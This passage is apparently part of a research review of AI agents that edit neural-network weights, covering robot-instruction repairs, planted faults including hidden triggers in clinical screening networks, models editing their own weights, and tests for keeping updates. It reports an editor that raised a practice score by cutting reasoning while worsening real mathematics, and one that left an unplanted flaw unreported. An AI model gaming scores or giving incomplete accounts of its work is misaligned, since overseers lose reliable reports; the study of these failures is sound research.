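where o is the camera image, V(o) is the output of the vision layers, I(c) is the list of tokens in instruction c, and z is the random noise used to generate a movement. F stands for the rest of the network, which the edit leaves unchanged. Let S be the set of edited rows. If no token in I(c) belongs to S, then E′[I(c)] = E[I(c)]. Every input to F is then the same as before, so the action is the same too. The same action should lead to the same next image, and the argument repeats until the episode ends.

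A ROME edit is not guaranteed to leave everything else alone, because it also changes the outputs for keys that overlap with the edited key. Editing one token's row in an embedding table leaves the other tokens' embeddings unchanged, because the table works as if each token had a key orthogonal to all the others.

The argument's main weakness is that the simulator doesn't always produce identical images. When Zhang and colleagues replayed 22 saved inputs, the original and edited controllers produced identical actions. In separately run episodes, however, up to 16 colour values in the first image differed by one brightness level. Such variation probably explains why one episode in another test went from failure to success with the edits from sessions A and B, even though its instruction contained no edited word.

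The proof would hold for any change to those 65 rows, including a harmful one. So the 430 unchanged outcomes confirm that the edit was confined to certain words, but they are no evidence that those words are safe to use. Session C gave "grapes" exactly the same row as "wine", so the controller can no longer distinguish "pick up the grapes" from "pick up the wine". It also moved the row for "pull" most of the way to the row for "open", which works for the benchmark's drawers but might not work for a request to pull a plate closer.

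How much the proof protects depends on which words people use. Session A's edit left 72% of the held-out instructions untouched, and session C's left 56% because it changed more words. The protection would disappear in a language model that uses the same table to choose its output words, as some do, because changing the row for "grapes" would change the score for writing "grapes" in any text.

### How much of the gain came from the word list

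Zhang and colleagues moved the same 65 rows by the same distances in random directions. Success fell slightly to 85.2%, with seven repairs and 15 regressions. They tried only one set of random directions, but the result suggests that the choice of target words mattered and that simply disturbing the rows would not have helped.

They also replaced each row with session C's target, without blending. This achieved most of the gain, raising success to 90.5%. Twenty instructions succeeded only with session C's blended edit, and nine only with full replacement. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061), so the benefit of blending is uncertain.

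With only one target word, full replacement is the same as swapping the word in the instruction before the controller reads it. A find-and-replace list should therefore give much of the same benefit without changing any weights. Zhang and colleagues did not test rewritten instructions, a handmade word list, or a LoRA adapter. The editor's main contribution was finding which words caused trouble and what to replace them with.

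In replays of saved inputs with seven unusual wordings, session B's edit reduced the median distance between the robot's planned movements and those for a plainer version of the instruction to 37% of its original value. Changing only the direction of the rows reduced it to 34%, while changing only their length had almost no effect. For one of the wordings, the planned movements moved closer to those for the plain version even though the activations at the end of the language layers moved further away, so an edit can restore the right action without restoring the usual representation.

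### Planted faults with a known repair

Three other studies planted faults in models, so the researchers knew what was wrong and could check whether the editor had fixed it.

Nusrat and Nusrat trained small networks, with 433 parameters each in the main tests, to screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans. Each network decided whether a request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist, according to four written rules. The researchers planted most of the flaws by making one rule apply in training only when another rule also applied. A network could then learn to ignore the first rule and still pass any test drawn from similar cases. Other networks learned a dose threshold that was wrong by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose), or a hidden trigger that sent certain requests to automated planning.

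Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received only the rules and the weights, with no test runs or ability to execute code. It found the flaw in 16 of 18 networks and removed it from all 16, changing a median of three parameters. In 14 of these repairs, none of about 420,000 test requests went from right to wrong. The other two repairs made 2 and 18 correct decisions wrong, all by sending requests to a physicist unnecessarily.

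The threshold repairs were the simplest. A unit in the network switches on when its weighted input plus a constant, called the bias, rises above zero. The relevant units compared the lowest achievable dose to the spinal cord with the requested limit, and switched on at a shortfall of

−10b/w gray

where b is the bias and w is the weight on the achievable dose. If w is 1 and b is −0.26, for example, the unit switches on at 2.6 gray. Setting b to zero moves that point to zero. The network could already compare the two doses, and the editor only had to correct the point at which it responded.

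In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave four vision models faults that can occur when someone moves a model to a new system. They inverted the images, flipped the small grids of weights that detect visual patterns, or changed the order of the outputs. In most rounds, the editor, again Claude Opus 5.5, did not know whether the model had a fault. It could run the model up to 50 times but could not see the original weights.

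The editor repaired 123 of 162 damaged models, where a repair meant recovering at least 80% of the lost score. It left all 21 undamaged models alone. Repairs succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs with a correct diagnosis and in none of the runs with a wrong one.

A weight edit can correct even a fault that lies outside the model. Suppose the system inverts every image, so that the correct input is z = −z′ + b, where z′ is the image the model receives and b is a known constant. The first layer multiplies its input by W, which gives

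Wz = (−W)z′ + Wb

Reversing the sign of W and adjusting a stored constant by Wb therefore cancels the inversion, except for small errors at the image border in some models.

In one object detector, the researchers added 6 to the bias that favours "background" over any object. Two of three editors found the change without using labelled images. During ordinary training, the gradients of the class biases always sum to zero, because the predicted probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one class is correct. If the biases start near zero, their sum should stay near zero. The editors found a sum of 6.03, almost all of it in the background class, and subtracted it.

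The third study, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, damaged a copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with strong random noise. The undamaged model acted as the editor, so the damage did not affect its reasoning. It was told only that some values in the copy were corrupted, and it read weights and ran tests only on that copy.

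The editor compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The editor then capped unusually large weights at 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others. On 200 held-out mathematics problems, the damaged copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The editor had tested the repair only on mathematics, but accuracy on six sets of image questions also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score.

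Smaller models in the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, all failed to repair their own damaged copies, which stayed at 0%.

### Damage outside the target

The repair to the 27-billion-parameter model unnecessarily capped weights in 19 intact matrices. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the extra capping had lowered accuracy by 22 points. Comparing the copy before and after the full repair could not reveal this loss, because the damaged copy had answered nothing correctly.

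Two edits to the clinical networks did serious harm, and both followed a wrong diagnosis. One network had no flaw, but the editor changed two parameters and broke 2,018 correct decisions. In another network, which had a hidden trigger, the editor attributed the fault to the wrong rule and changed one parameter. The trigger remained, and 1,181 requests that had correctly gone to a physicist now went to automated planning. In both cases the editor had reached its time or output limit, and the researchers had asked it for a final answer anyway.

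Some repairs also failed when the network ran in the common 16-bit number format, though they had worked almost perfectly in the original format. The largest number the 16-bit format can hold is 65,504, but the editor had written weights as large as 20 million. Every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed. In most of these networks the score became undefined. Only a score above zero sends a request to a physicist, so every request went to automated planning.

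The vision edits were safer. None lowered a model's score by more than half a point, whereas general adaptation methods often damaged healthy models. Re-estimating normalisation statistics, minimising entropy and full fine-tuning lowered the scores of healthy segmentation models by between 0.4 and 7 points, and re-estimating the statistics lowered the object detector's score by about 26 points.

Changing fewer parameters usually helps limit side effects, but doesn't guarantee it. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models edit smaller language models to do simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, without examples in the prompt. They then measured the edited models' perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better.

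| Parameters changed | Edits that raised perplexity by more than 5% |
|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 0 of 44 |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 4 of 41 |
| Over 10 million | 5 of 14 |

Measuring perplexity did not reveal all of the damage. Sixteen edits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 13 points, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 parameters.

### Whether a simpler method would do

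Ordinary fine-tuning repaired all 18 flawed clinical networks, including the three with hidden triggers. It used 200,000 labelled requests and took about three seconds. It changed nearly every parameter but broke a median of three correct decisions, so a large change to the weights need not change behaviour much. The editor's repairs broke slightly fewer correct decisions and are much easier for a person to inspect.

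A simple script did worse than the editor. Nusrat and Nusrat specified which rule was broken, and the script wrote a standard check into the least active units. It repaired all 18 networks but broke correct decisions in six, including 5,074 in one network. Random edits of the same size as the editor's left about half the errors in place and damaged the rest of the network.

For the vision models, Li and colleagues wrote a script after seeing the editor's solutions. The script repaired 30 of 48 damaged models, and the editor repaired 33. On five new types of fault, the editor repaired all 15 models and the script only four. The second comparison favours the editor because the researchers deliberately chose faults the script did not cover. A script may be enough once someone knows what to look for.

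That probably applies to the damaged language model too. Li and colleagues added the same kind of noise to vision models, and a script that set abnormally large rows to zero recovered 94% to 100% of the lost score. Nobody has reported trying that script on the language model.

### What the successful repairs share

The four main cases have several features in common, although none of the features is present in the same way in all of them.

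| Case | Origin of the fault | Narrow cause | Was the skill intact? | What protects other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot wording | Natural | Rows for certain words | Yes | The controller doesn't read those rows for other wordings |
| Clinical networks | Planted through training data | An ignored rule, a shifted threshold or a trigger | Sometimes | New checks respond only when a rule applies |
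| Vision models | Planted directly | Usually one reversible change | Yes | Reversing the change restores the whole model |
| Copy of a language model | Planted directly | Eight corrupted rows | Mostly | The correct repair changes only the damaged matrix |

A small edit can repair a fault with a narrow cause, but the editor has to find the cause first. The noise in the language model was unusually easy to find because noise strong enough to break the model also produced weights far outside the normal range. The researchers had tried weaker noise in the same rows, at a tenth and three-tenths of the final strength, and it hardly affected accuracy.

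When a skill is intact, the edit doesn't have to supply much. The robot could already turn on a stove, and a flipped set of weights contains the same numbers as the original. The clinical networks are a partial exception, because the editor wrote new checks for several of the ignored rules. In the pilot networks, it built these almost entirely from units that had rarely been active. The same editor wrote two complete networks from the four rules, and both were correct on all 190,778 test requests. An editor can therefore add a missing ability to a tiny network when that ability amounts to a few comparisons, but grasping a bottle can't be described that briefly.

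The repair also has to act on the right inputs and no others. The robot edit does this with individual words. Many of the smallest edits in Skianis and Likas's experiments used a gate, which is a nearly unused unit that the editor sets to respond to a particular prompt format. If k is the pattern that the gate detects, x is the model's activations and v is the change that produces the task, the unit adds roughly

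(k · x)² v

for a positive match. A match of 1 adds all of v, while a match of 0.1 adds only 1% of it.

These gates responded more to the format of the prompt than to the task. Their median response was 6.1 on the intended task, 4.0 on five other tasks in the same format, and zero on ordinary text. This may explain how an edit can interfere with other tasks without changing perplexity.

A narrow gate can also miss inputs that need the repair. When Skianis and Likas switched to a question-and-answer format, the accuracy of edits by Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 88.5% to 13%. In another experiment, they told GPT-6 Astra that they would score its edits on four wordings. Average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84% and the median edit grew to 8.7 million parameters. The robot edit has the same limitation. Of the 430 instructions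 without an edited word, 19 failed before the edit, and all 19 still failed after it.

Only the robot's fault arose naturally, and even there the unusual wordings came from a benchmark designed to test paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 further sessions on other robot faults, and none produced a confirmed repair. Planted faults are easier in one respect, because researchers can usually ensure that a repair exists. Li and colleagues note that real systems fail in messier ways than the clean, structured faults they studied. The clinical study also contained one unplanted flaw. Among requests whose only problem was a missing body structure, four pilot networks sent about a quarter to automated planning. The editor repaired the planted flaw in all four networks but did not report the unplanted one.

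## Which failures can small updates not repair?

Small weight edits have rarely given a model a skill it lacked. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues offered the usual explanation in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). According to Barry's *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), they concluded that an edit could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but couldn't add a missing one. That distinction fits many later results, but edits have also failed to repair some faults that look like obstacles.

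### An edit that stopped a model repeating itself

Takehi and colleagues' best-known edit was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which cut that share to 33.1% and raised accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers had asked GPT-6 Astra only to improve the model's mathematics, but the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, also rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Zhang and colleagues recreated the edit and measured 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500.

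To find the fault, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of useful reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of text gave a direction u, scaled to length 1. Each feed-forward block adds a weighted sum of the columns of a matrix to the activations, and some columns push them along u. The edit changed each selected column w to

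w′ = w − α(u · w)u

When α is 1, the column no longer pushes along u. Astra set α to 6, which turns a push of a into a push of −5a, away from looping. Astra applied this to 64 columns in each of two layers. Accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 55%, while using a random direction gave 12.5%.

Critics soon pointed out that much of the gain came from stopping the loops. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argued that the model had never been bad at mathematics as such. Barry matched the edit by using a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to choose the columns and the size of each change. The resulting edit altered 16,291 weights and scored 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. A version that found its direction with a simple repetition detector and no language model scored 47.8%.

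ZhiW and three colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit amounts to activation steering whose strength depends on the current activations. They also noted that the prompt had told Astra looping might be a problem. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra had run the model and written Python programs for this repair, unlike in the experiments where it read raw weights. These objections concern the method's novelty and do not undermine the repair itself.

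The best evidence that the model could already do the mathematics comes from ordinary training. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights on its own correct answers, which contained no mathematics new to it. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, and fifty examples were enough. At the full token limit, Astra's edit alone scored 52.1% in Syed's tests, and adding Syed's largest edit at half strength raised the score to 62.2%.

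Astra's edit therefore removed only part of the obstacle. In the original test, about 48% of the edited model's answers were right and 33% still ran out of space. The remaining 19% or so were presumably complete but wrong, which makes them the most likely cases of missing ability.

Takehi and colleagues also used Astra to try to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its mathematics score hardly changed. That result fits their conclusion, but it is one comparison with a much smaller model from a different family.

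### Sixteen more searches

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the method on seven tests and two sizes of Qwen3.5. GPT-6 Astra searched for a useful edit 16 separate times, with up to 50 requests to run or probe the model in each search. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out questions before and after editing. An asterisk marks an edit that Astra discarded in favour of the original weights.

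| Test | 0.8B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 8.35 → 37.80 | 97.70 → 97.35* |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.40 → 58.12 | 89.30 → 91.14 |
| SciBench (science problems) | 1.38 → 18.49 | 72.46 → 75.49 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 25.25 → 29.67 | 80.05 → 81.06* |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.54 → 3.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.17 → 35.07* | 82.89 → 82.15* |
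| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57 → 10.81* | 34.57 → 33.46* |

The gain of 29.45 points on MATH-500 came from changing 1,023 values in a single column. The same edit raised the small model's SciBench score by 20.10 points, more than the edit made for SciBench did. It also raised IFEval by 12.18 points and GPQA Diamond by 3.03, but SciCode stayed at zero. Better mathematics wouldn't by itself make a model follow formatting instructions, so these gains suggest a shared obstacle, probably the loops again.

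Astra kept no edit for MMLU-Pro or MedXpertQA at either size. The distinction predicts this, because both tests depend heavily on stored facts.

The 9B model gained at most about three points on any test. It had almost no room to improve on MATH-500, but that can't explain its results in medicine and programming, where it started at 34.57% and 1.54%, respectively. The small rise on SciCode is consistent with solving one more of the 65 problems.

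Two more searches for an edit to improve the small model's mathematics found edits with gains of 5.00 and 27.30 points, although each edit changed at least a million values. If Hu and colleagues had run only the search that gained five points, they might have concluded that editing could do little to improve this model's mathematics.

### Handwriting the model can't read

*Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-0.8B, which also accepts images, to test edits on skills that have no single fault to correct. Claude Opus 5.5 searched twice on each of six tasks, which involved reading English and Arabic handwriting, transcribing printed pages, extracting tables and solving visual mathematics problems. The researchers kept the final test questions on a separate machine.

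Most of the successful edits changed how the model wrote. On printed English pages, the model's first token usually led it to write web-page code, but it read the pages well when it wrote in the right format. Correcting that token helped cut the character error rate (wrong, missing or extra characters, divided by the length of the correct text) from 0.67 to 0.36.

On English handwriting, the editor detected that the reference transcripts put a space before punctuation marks. An edit that added these spaces cut word errors by 43% but barely changed character errors. A few lines of ordinary code would have added the same spaces, and on the practice data, a spacing rule raised the score more than the edit did.

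Arabic handwriting was a different problem because the model often couldn't make out the letters. The editor calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's first guess would raise the average probability of the right token only from 0.269 to 0.30. It made one edit to the connector, which passes image information to the language layers, and the model read worse at every difficulty level. None of the twelve searches kept an edit to the connector or the vision layers.

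The shorter search still cut the character error rate on Arabic handwriting from 0.82 to 0.66. Hennara and colleagues attribute this to the model more consistently transcribing text it could already partly read. The longer search ended at 0.90, worse than before editing, although a few answers that run on far too long can dominate these averages.

In five of the six tasks, suppressing a wrong token made another wrong token the most likely. Suppression helps only if the right token was originally the second most likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong token a probability of 0.6, another wrong token 0.3 and the right token 0.1. If an edit removes the first, the other two rise proportionally, to 0.75 and 0.25, and the most likely token is still wrong.

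### Better scores for the wrong reason

In the visual mathematics task, the editor improved its practice score in a way that made the model worse at mathematics. A 256-token limit on answers cut off about two-thirds of the original model's replies. Finished replies were right 67% to 75% of the time, compared with 4% to 7% for those cut off. Both searches produced edits that steered the model towards shorter answers. An early version taught the model to skip its reasoning, and the practice score fell from 26.6% to 14.1%. The editor then revised its examples and limited when the steering applied, and the final edit from the longer search gained 4.3 points on reserved practice questions.

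The final test used 246 questions from MathVision, a harder benchmark. Accuracy fell from 24.8% to 19.9% (12 fewer correct answers) with the edit from the shorter search, and to 17.1% (19 fewer) with the edit from the longer search. The edit for Arabic handwriting, which is unrelated to mathematics, gained seven questions on the same test, a gain Hennara and colleagues attributed to chance. Chance might also explain much of the 12-question loss, but it is a less plausible explanation for the 19-question loss.

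The difference in accuracy between finished and unfinished replies was a poor predictor of how much shortening replies would help. The questions the model finished answering were probably easier, so making it finish the others would not have made it right on 70% of them.

The MATH-500 edit also worked by helping the model finish its answers. Most of the excess text was repetition, so the model lost little by dropping it. But shortening a useful chain of reasoning removes steps that the answer depends on.

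### Robots in unfamiliar situations

GPT-6 Astra discarded its edit in 12 of Zhang and colleagues' 13 sessions on other robot faults. The one edit it kept made no clear difference on held-out tests.

Three of these sessions dealt with scenes where someone had moved the objects or changed the task. π0.5, the controller from the successful repair, succeeded in only 28.0% of the episodes with new positions and 26.3% of those with new tasks. It often carried out the task it had learned for that scene instead. In one session, the editor reduced five unusually large rows in the part of the network that encodes image positions. The robot succeeded in 434 of 768 practice episodes with one set of weights and 433 with the other, so the editor withdrew the edit. Zhang and colleagues tested it anyway. Successes rose from 868 to 890 out of 1,484, mostly in episodes where objects looked different. With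 objects in new positions, the success rate fell slightly, from 28.0% to 27.3%.

In three sessions on recovering from errors, 141 of 178 failed episodes contained at least six switches between opening and closing the gripper. The switches added up because failed episodes lasted longer, not because they had more switches per step than successful ones. So although the switching resembles the loops in the language model, these counts don't suggest that suppressing it would fix the failures.

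After another edit, the robot reopened its gripper 15% of the time after closing it on nothing, up from 5%. That seems the right response, but successes fell from 213 to 208 out of 352. To recover, the robot must also find the object again and approach it from wherever the robot has ended up.

FastWAM, a second robot controller, produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with Takehi and colleagues' distinction. Some benchmark instructions end with leftover scene data, such as "view 0 0 100 2 354 initstate 0". FastWAM succeeded in 70.0% of 210 episodes without this text and 48.6% with it. It clearly had the skill, and deleting the text would restore its performance.

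Four sessions failed to produce a reliable weight repair. The first raised successes from 334 to 359 out of 700, but the editor withdrew its edit after it failed a check on reworded instructions. The other three started from the first session's notes. Two went back to the original weights, and the third kept an edit that raised success only from 48.0% to 48.7%, which could easily be chance. The editor's probes suggest that the extra text also changes how the network represents the words describing the task. If so, suppressing the response to the extra text would leave those representations distorted.

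### Faults with no single location

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, studied another kind of failure in which the model can clearly do the task. In 677 school mathematics problems, they changed either the characters' names or the way a number was written, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". The models solved the original but got the altered version wrong in 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs, depending on the model.

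They then looked for where each failure arose, using activation patching. The researchers ran the model on both versions and copied activations from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. If this restored the right answer, they counted the failure as recovered. They sorted the results into three classes:

- *Localised:* patching a layer recovers more than half of the failures.
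- *Distributed:* patching recovers fewer than a tenth, and switching off attention layers recovers more than switching off feed-forward layers.
- *Entangled:* patching recovers fewer than a tenth, and switching off feed-forward layers recovers more.

To test whether the classes predict how easy a failure is to repair, the researchers steered each model with the average difference between its activations on the original and altered problems. They also fine-tuned a few selected layers.

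| Model | Class | Recovered by patching | Recovered by steering | Recovered by fine-tuning selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Localised | 43 of 60 | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 25 of 222 (11.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | Distributed | 3 of 60 | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Entangled | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The localised failures were the easiest to repair, but about 88% of them remained. A likely reason is that patching gives the model the correct activations for each particular problem, while steering makes the same average correction to every problem. The failures may need different corrections even if they all pass through the same layer. Locating a fault therefore does not show that one fixed edit can remove it.

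Each class also contains only one model, so the results can't separate the effect of the class from other differences between Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The difference in steering results between Llama and Qwen could be chance (p is about 0.09), though the difference between Llama and Mistral probably isn't.

The distinction between distributed and entangled failures is even less clear. In Mistral, switching off attention recovered 27 of 60 failures and switching off feed-forward layers recovered 21. In Qwen the numbers were 24 and 29. Switching off part of one layer could recover nearly half of Qwen's failures, which is odd because patching recovered none. Those failures may be less spread out than their class suggests. Or, since the researchers tried every layer in turn, some of the disturbances may have produced the right answer by luck.

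### Repairs that later text undoes

A repair can also work at first and then fail as the model processes more text. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a user changes a preference, for example from gluten-free meals to Mediterranean ones. A model asked for the current preference may give the old one.

When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave an old answer, their final activations usually still encoded the newer value. A linear probe of those activations assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% and 82.2%, respectively. As with FastWAM's leftover text, an obstacle seems to keep the model from selecting information it has.

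In transformers, each token has a key, a list of numbers used to calculate how much attention later tokens give it. In the small model Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues copied the key for the updated value from a successful run into a failed one. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

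Competition for attention helps explain the drop. In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, the chance of copying the current value, relative to copying any of k old ones, is

exp(s) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_k)]

where s is the attention score of the current value and s₁ to s_k are those of the old values. If all the scores are equal and there are four old values, the current one is copied a fifth of the time. Each further mention of an old value adds a term to the bottom of the fraction, even if nothing happens to the current value's own score.

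The researchers had more success when they intervened as the model answered. They added a bias β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from those of the old ones, which multiplies the ratio by exp(2β). With β at 1, the share in the example rises from 20% to about 65%. When they adjusted β for each input, accuracy in five models rose from 5–47% to 81–95%, and at least 98% of previously correct answers stayed correct. A fixed bias was less reliable, and in Qwen2.5-14B it corrected only 13 of 491 old answers.

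Redirecting attention leaves the weights unchanged, but it needs a separate program that already tracks which value is current. That program could instead put the value in the prompt. This reminder worked better than redirecting attention for the Qwen and Mistral models, but worse for Llama and Gemma.

### What a failed search can show

None of these failures proves that a suitable edit doesn't exist. The editors had between 10 and 50 requests to run or probe the model, and the three mathematics searches by Hu and colleagues show how much luck matters with so few. Zhang and colleagues call the distinction between obstacles and missing abilities "a productive hypothesis, not a proven boundary".

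Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they call an ability missing because no edit brought it out, since no result could then disprove the distinction. They need separate evidence that the model has the skill, such as success with different wording or with irrelevant text removed. That evidence exists for FastWAM and the altered mathematics problems, but the repairs still mostly failed. An intact skill seems to make a repair more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

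Editors are poor at telling difficult edits from impossible ones. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) asked them to sort a mixture of the two, counting an edit as impossible if it would require knowledge the model had never had. Three Claude models scored about 0.49 to 0.50 out of 1, roughly what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26.

Four other tasks in the same benchmark involved stopping reasoning loops, a typical removable obstacle. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored zero on all four. Some of those zeros may not reflect failed repairs, because any run that the benchmark's automatic audit flags scores zero until a person reviews it. Marasini and colleagues found reference solutions for most of the benchmark's tasks, but about half of these relied on help that the editors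 didn't have, such as gradient training. Such a solution shows that good weights exist, but an editor working by analysis alone may still be unable to find them.

Gradient training can teach some of the missing skills. Hennara and colleagues note that small vision-language models learn to read Arabic when trained on the same kind of data. Editors can also add an ability that comes down to simple rules, as with the clinical networks. Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 on the WeightBench tasks that involved writing a network's weights from scratch, such as for simple video games. Reading handwriting doesn't come down to comparable rules.

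One way to test whether a small edit could ever give the model such a skill would be to train it to read Arabic handwriting, then shrink the resulting weight change to the size of the edits that Opus 5.5 made. If the model could still read the handwriting, a small enough edit existed and the search had missed it.

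## How can an update be tested before it is kept?

The easiest check is whether an update lowered the loss on the data that produced it. That is weak evidence for keeping the update, because a small gradient step lowers this loss by design. To a first approximation,

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η‖∇L(θ)‖²

and the amount subtracted is never negative. A lower L therefore confirms only that the step did what gradient steps do.

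The size of the drop in loss is no better a guide to whether an update is harmful. In the single-update comparisons from *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, models that had learned from a frozen copy's text lowered the loss on the latest chunk by 0.145 nats and raised it on the next human-written passage by only 0.002. Models in the Closed Loop lowered the loss on their own chunk by only a quarter as much, but raised it on the next human-written passage by about 20 times as much.

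Testing on real tasks can also fail if the cases are badly chosen. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model edited its own weights and tested the edits only on problems it already got wrong. This test could show whether an edit fixed those problems, but not whether it broke the model's ability to solve others. The model submitted its edit, and its accuracy on 200 held-out problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

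### Comparing the same cases before and after

A sounder test runs the original and updated models on the same inputs, with the same random seeds and, for a robot, the same starting positions. The tester then counts the repairs g and the regressions l among n cases. The net gain is (g − l)/n, and its standard error is about

√{[(g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²]/n}

The error grows with the number of cases that change in either direction. In the robot study, Zhang and colleagues counted 48 repairs and four regressions in 765 instructions for the edit from session C, a gain of 5.75 points (95% interval 3.95 to 7.55). If they had given each controller its own set of 765 instructions and seen the same success rates, the interval would have run from about 2.7 to 8.9, and they would have needed three times as many instructions to match the precision of the paired test.

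The two counts also provide a test of whether an improvement is due to chance. If an update makes no net difference, each changed case is as likely to be a repair as a regression, like a coin toss. The probability that five changed cases are all repairs is then 1/32, or about 3%.

Fan and colleagues found that the same model, run twice with the same seeds, could start an answer identically and then diverge, so one changed answer does not prove that an update had an effect. Comparing two runs of the original model first would show how many changes to expect without any update. If the model answers each problem several times, the tester should average the scores of those answers and count the problem once, because answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

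The test cases must also be new to whoever made the update. Suppose an editor tries 20 useless edits and measures each with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking edit will appear to gain about 2.2 points. Choosing the best-looking edit this way may explain some of the practice gains that vanished on held-out data in the robot and handwriting experiments.

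*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) builds and ranks candidate updates on one set of examples and checks them on another. The ranking subtracts a penalty for each regression. The method returns the original model if no candidate's gain has a lower confidence bound above zero. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for candidates that neither pass nor fail. An inconclusive candidate gets a full training run only if the operator has set aside a budget for one. Otherwise, the original model stays in place.

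### What a clean result can rule out

A test without a single regression still leaves room for some. If an update breaks a fraction r of requests, the probability that none of n independent test cases breaks is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For the 430 robot instructions whose outcomes did not change, the bound is about 0.7%. At a million requests a day, a 0.7% regression rate would mean 7,000 newly broken answers daily.

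To show with 95% confidence that an update causes regressions in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a tester needs 29,956 test cases with no regressions. If one case regresses, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

Even these figures are optimistic for the robot. Only 411 of the 430 instructions had succeeded before the edit, and those that had failed can't regress, so the bound rises to 0.73% of working instructions. Many of the instructions also reword the same tasks, and Zhang and colleagues ran them all with one seed, so they provide less information than 430 independent cases would.

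Here a structural argument is much stronger than sampling. The controller never reads the edited rows when an instruction contains no edited word, so the edit cannot affect any such instruction, tested or not. For instructions that do contain an edited word, the only evidence is the sample, in which the edit broke four of the 249 that had worked. The true failure rate among such instructions could be as high as 3.6%.

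For most gradient updates, testers cannot prove that the model's behavior on any given input is unchanged, because every input passes through the changed weights. A complete reset does provide that proof for later requests, because it restores the weights that evaluators tested. When a proof covers some inputs, testers can draw the whole test sample from the others.

### A model that tested edits to itself

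Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model edited its own undamaged weights. In each session, the model could make up to 20 requests to run itself on practice problems or read its activations. The researchers reserved 300 other problems for testing and kept them from the model. If the model settled on an edit, their software tested it once on 256 of these problems, with two answers to each, and showed the model the result. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

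| Session | Decision | Change on reserved problems (points) | Change on 490 held-out problems (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | +2.5 | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Submitted | +6.6 | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Withdrew before the reserved test | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew after the reserved test | +0.2 each | Not tested |
| 8 | Submitted | +2.5 | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

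The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. In three of them, everything it tried had already failed its own tests. In the other two, it withdrew an edit after the reserved test. Nobody evaluated those two edits, so it may have discarded something useful.

The reserved test filtered out edits with no visible benefit, but it predicted poorly how much the others would help. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 had the same reserved score, yet one gained half a point on held-out problems and the other gained 6.6 points. The standard error of 1.2 points explains part of the difference. The reserved test also cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

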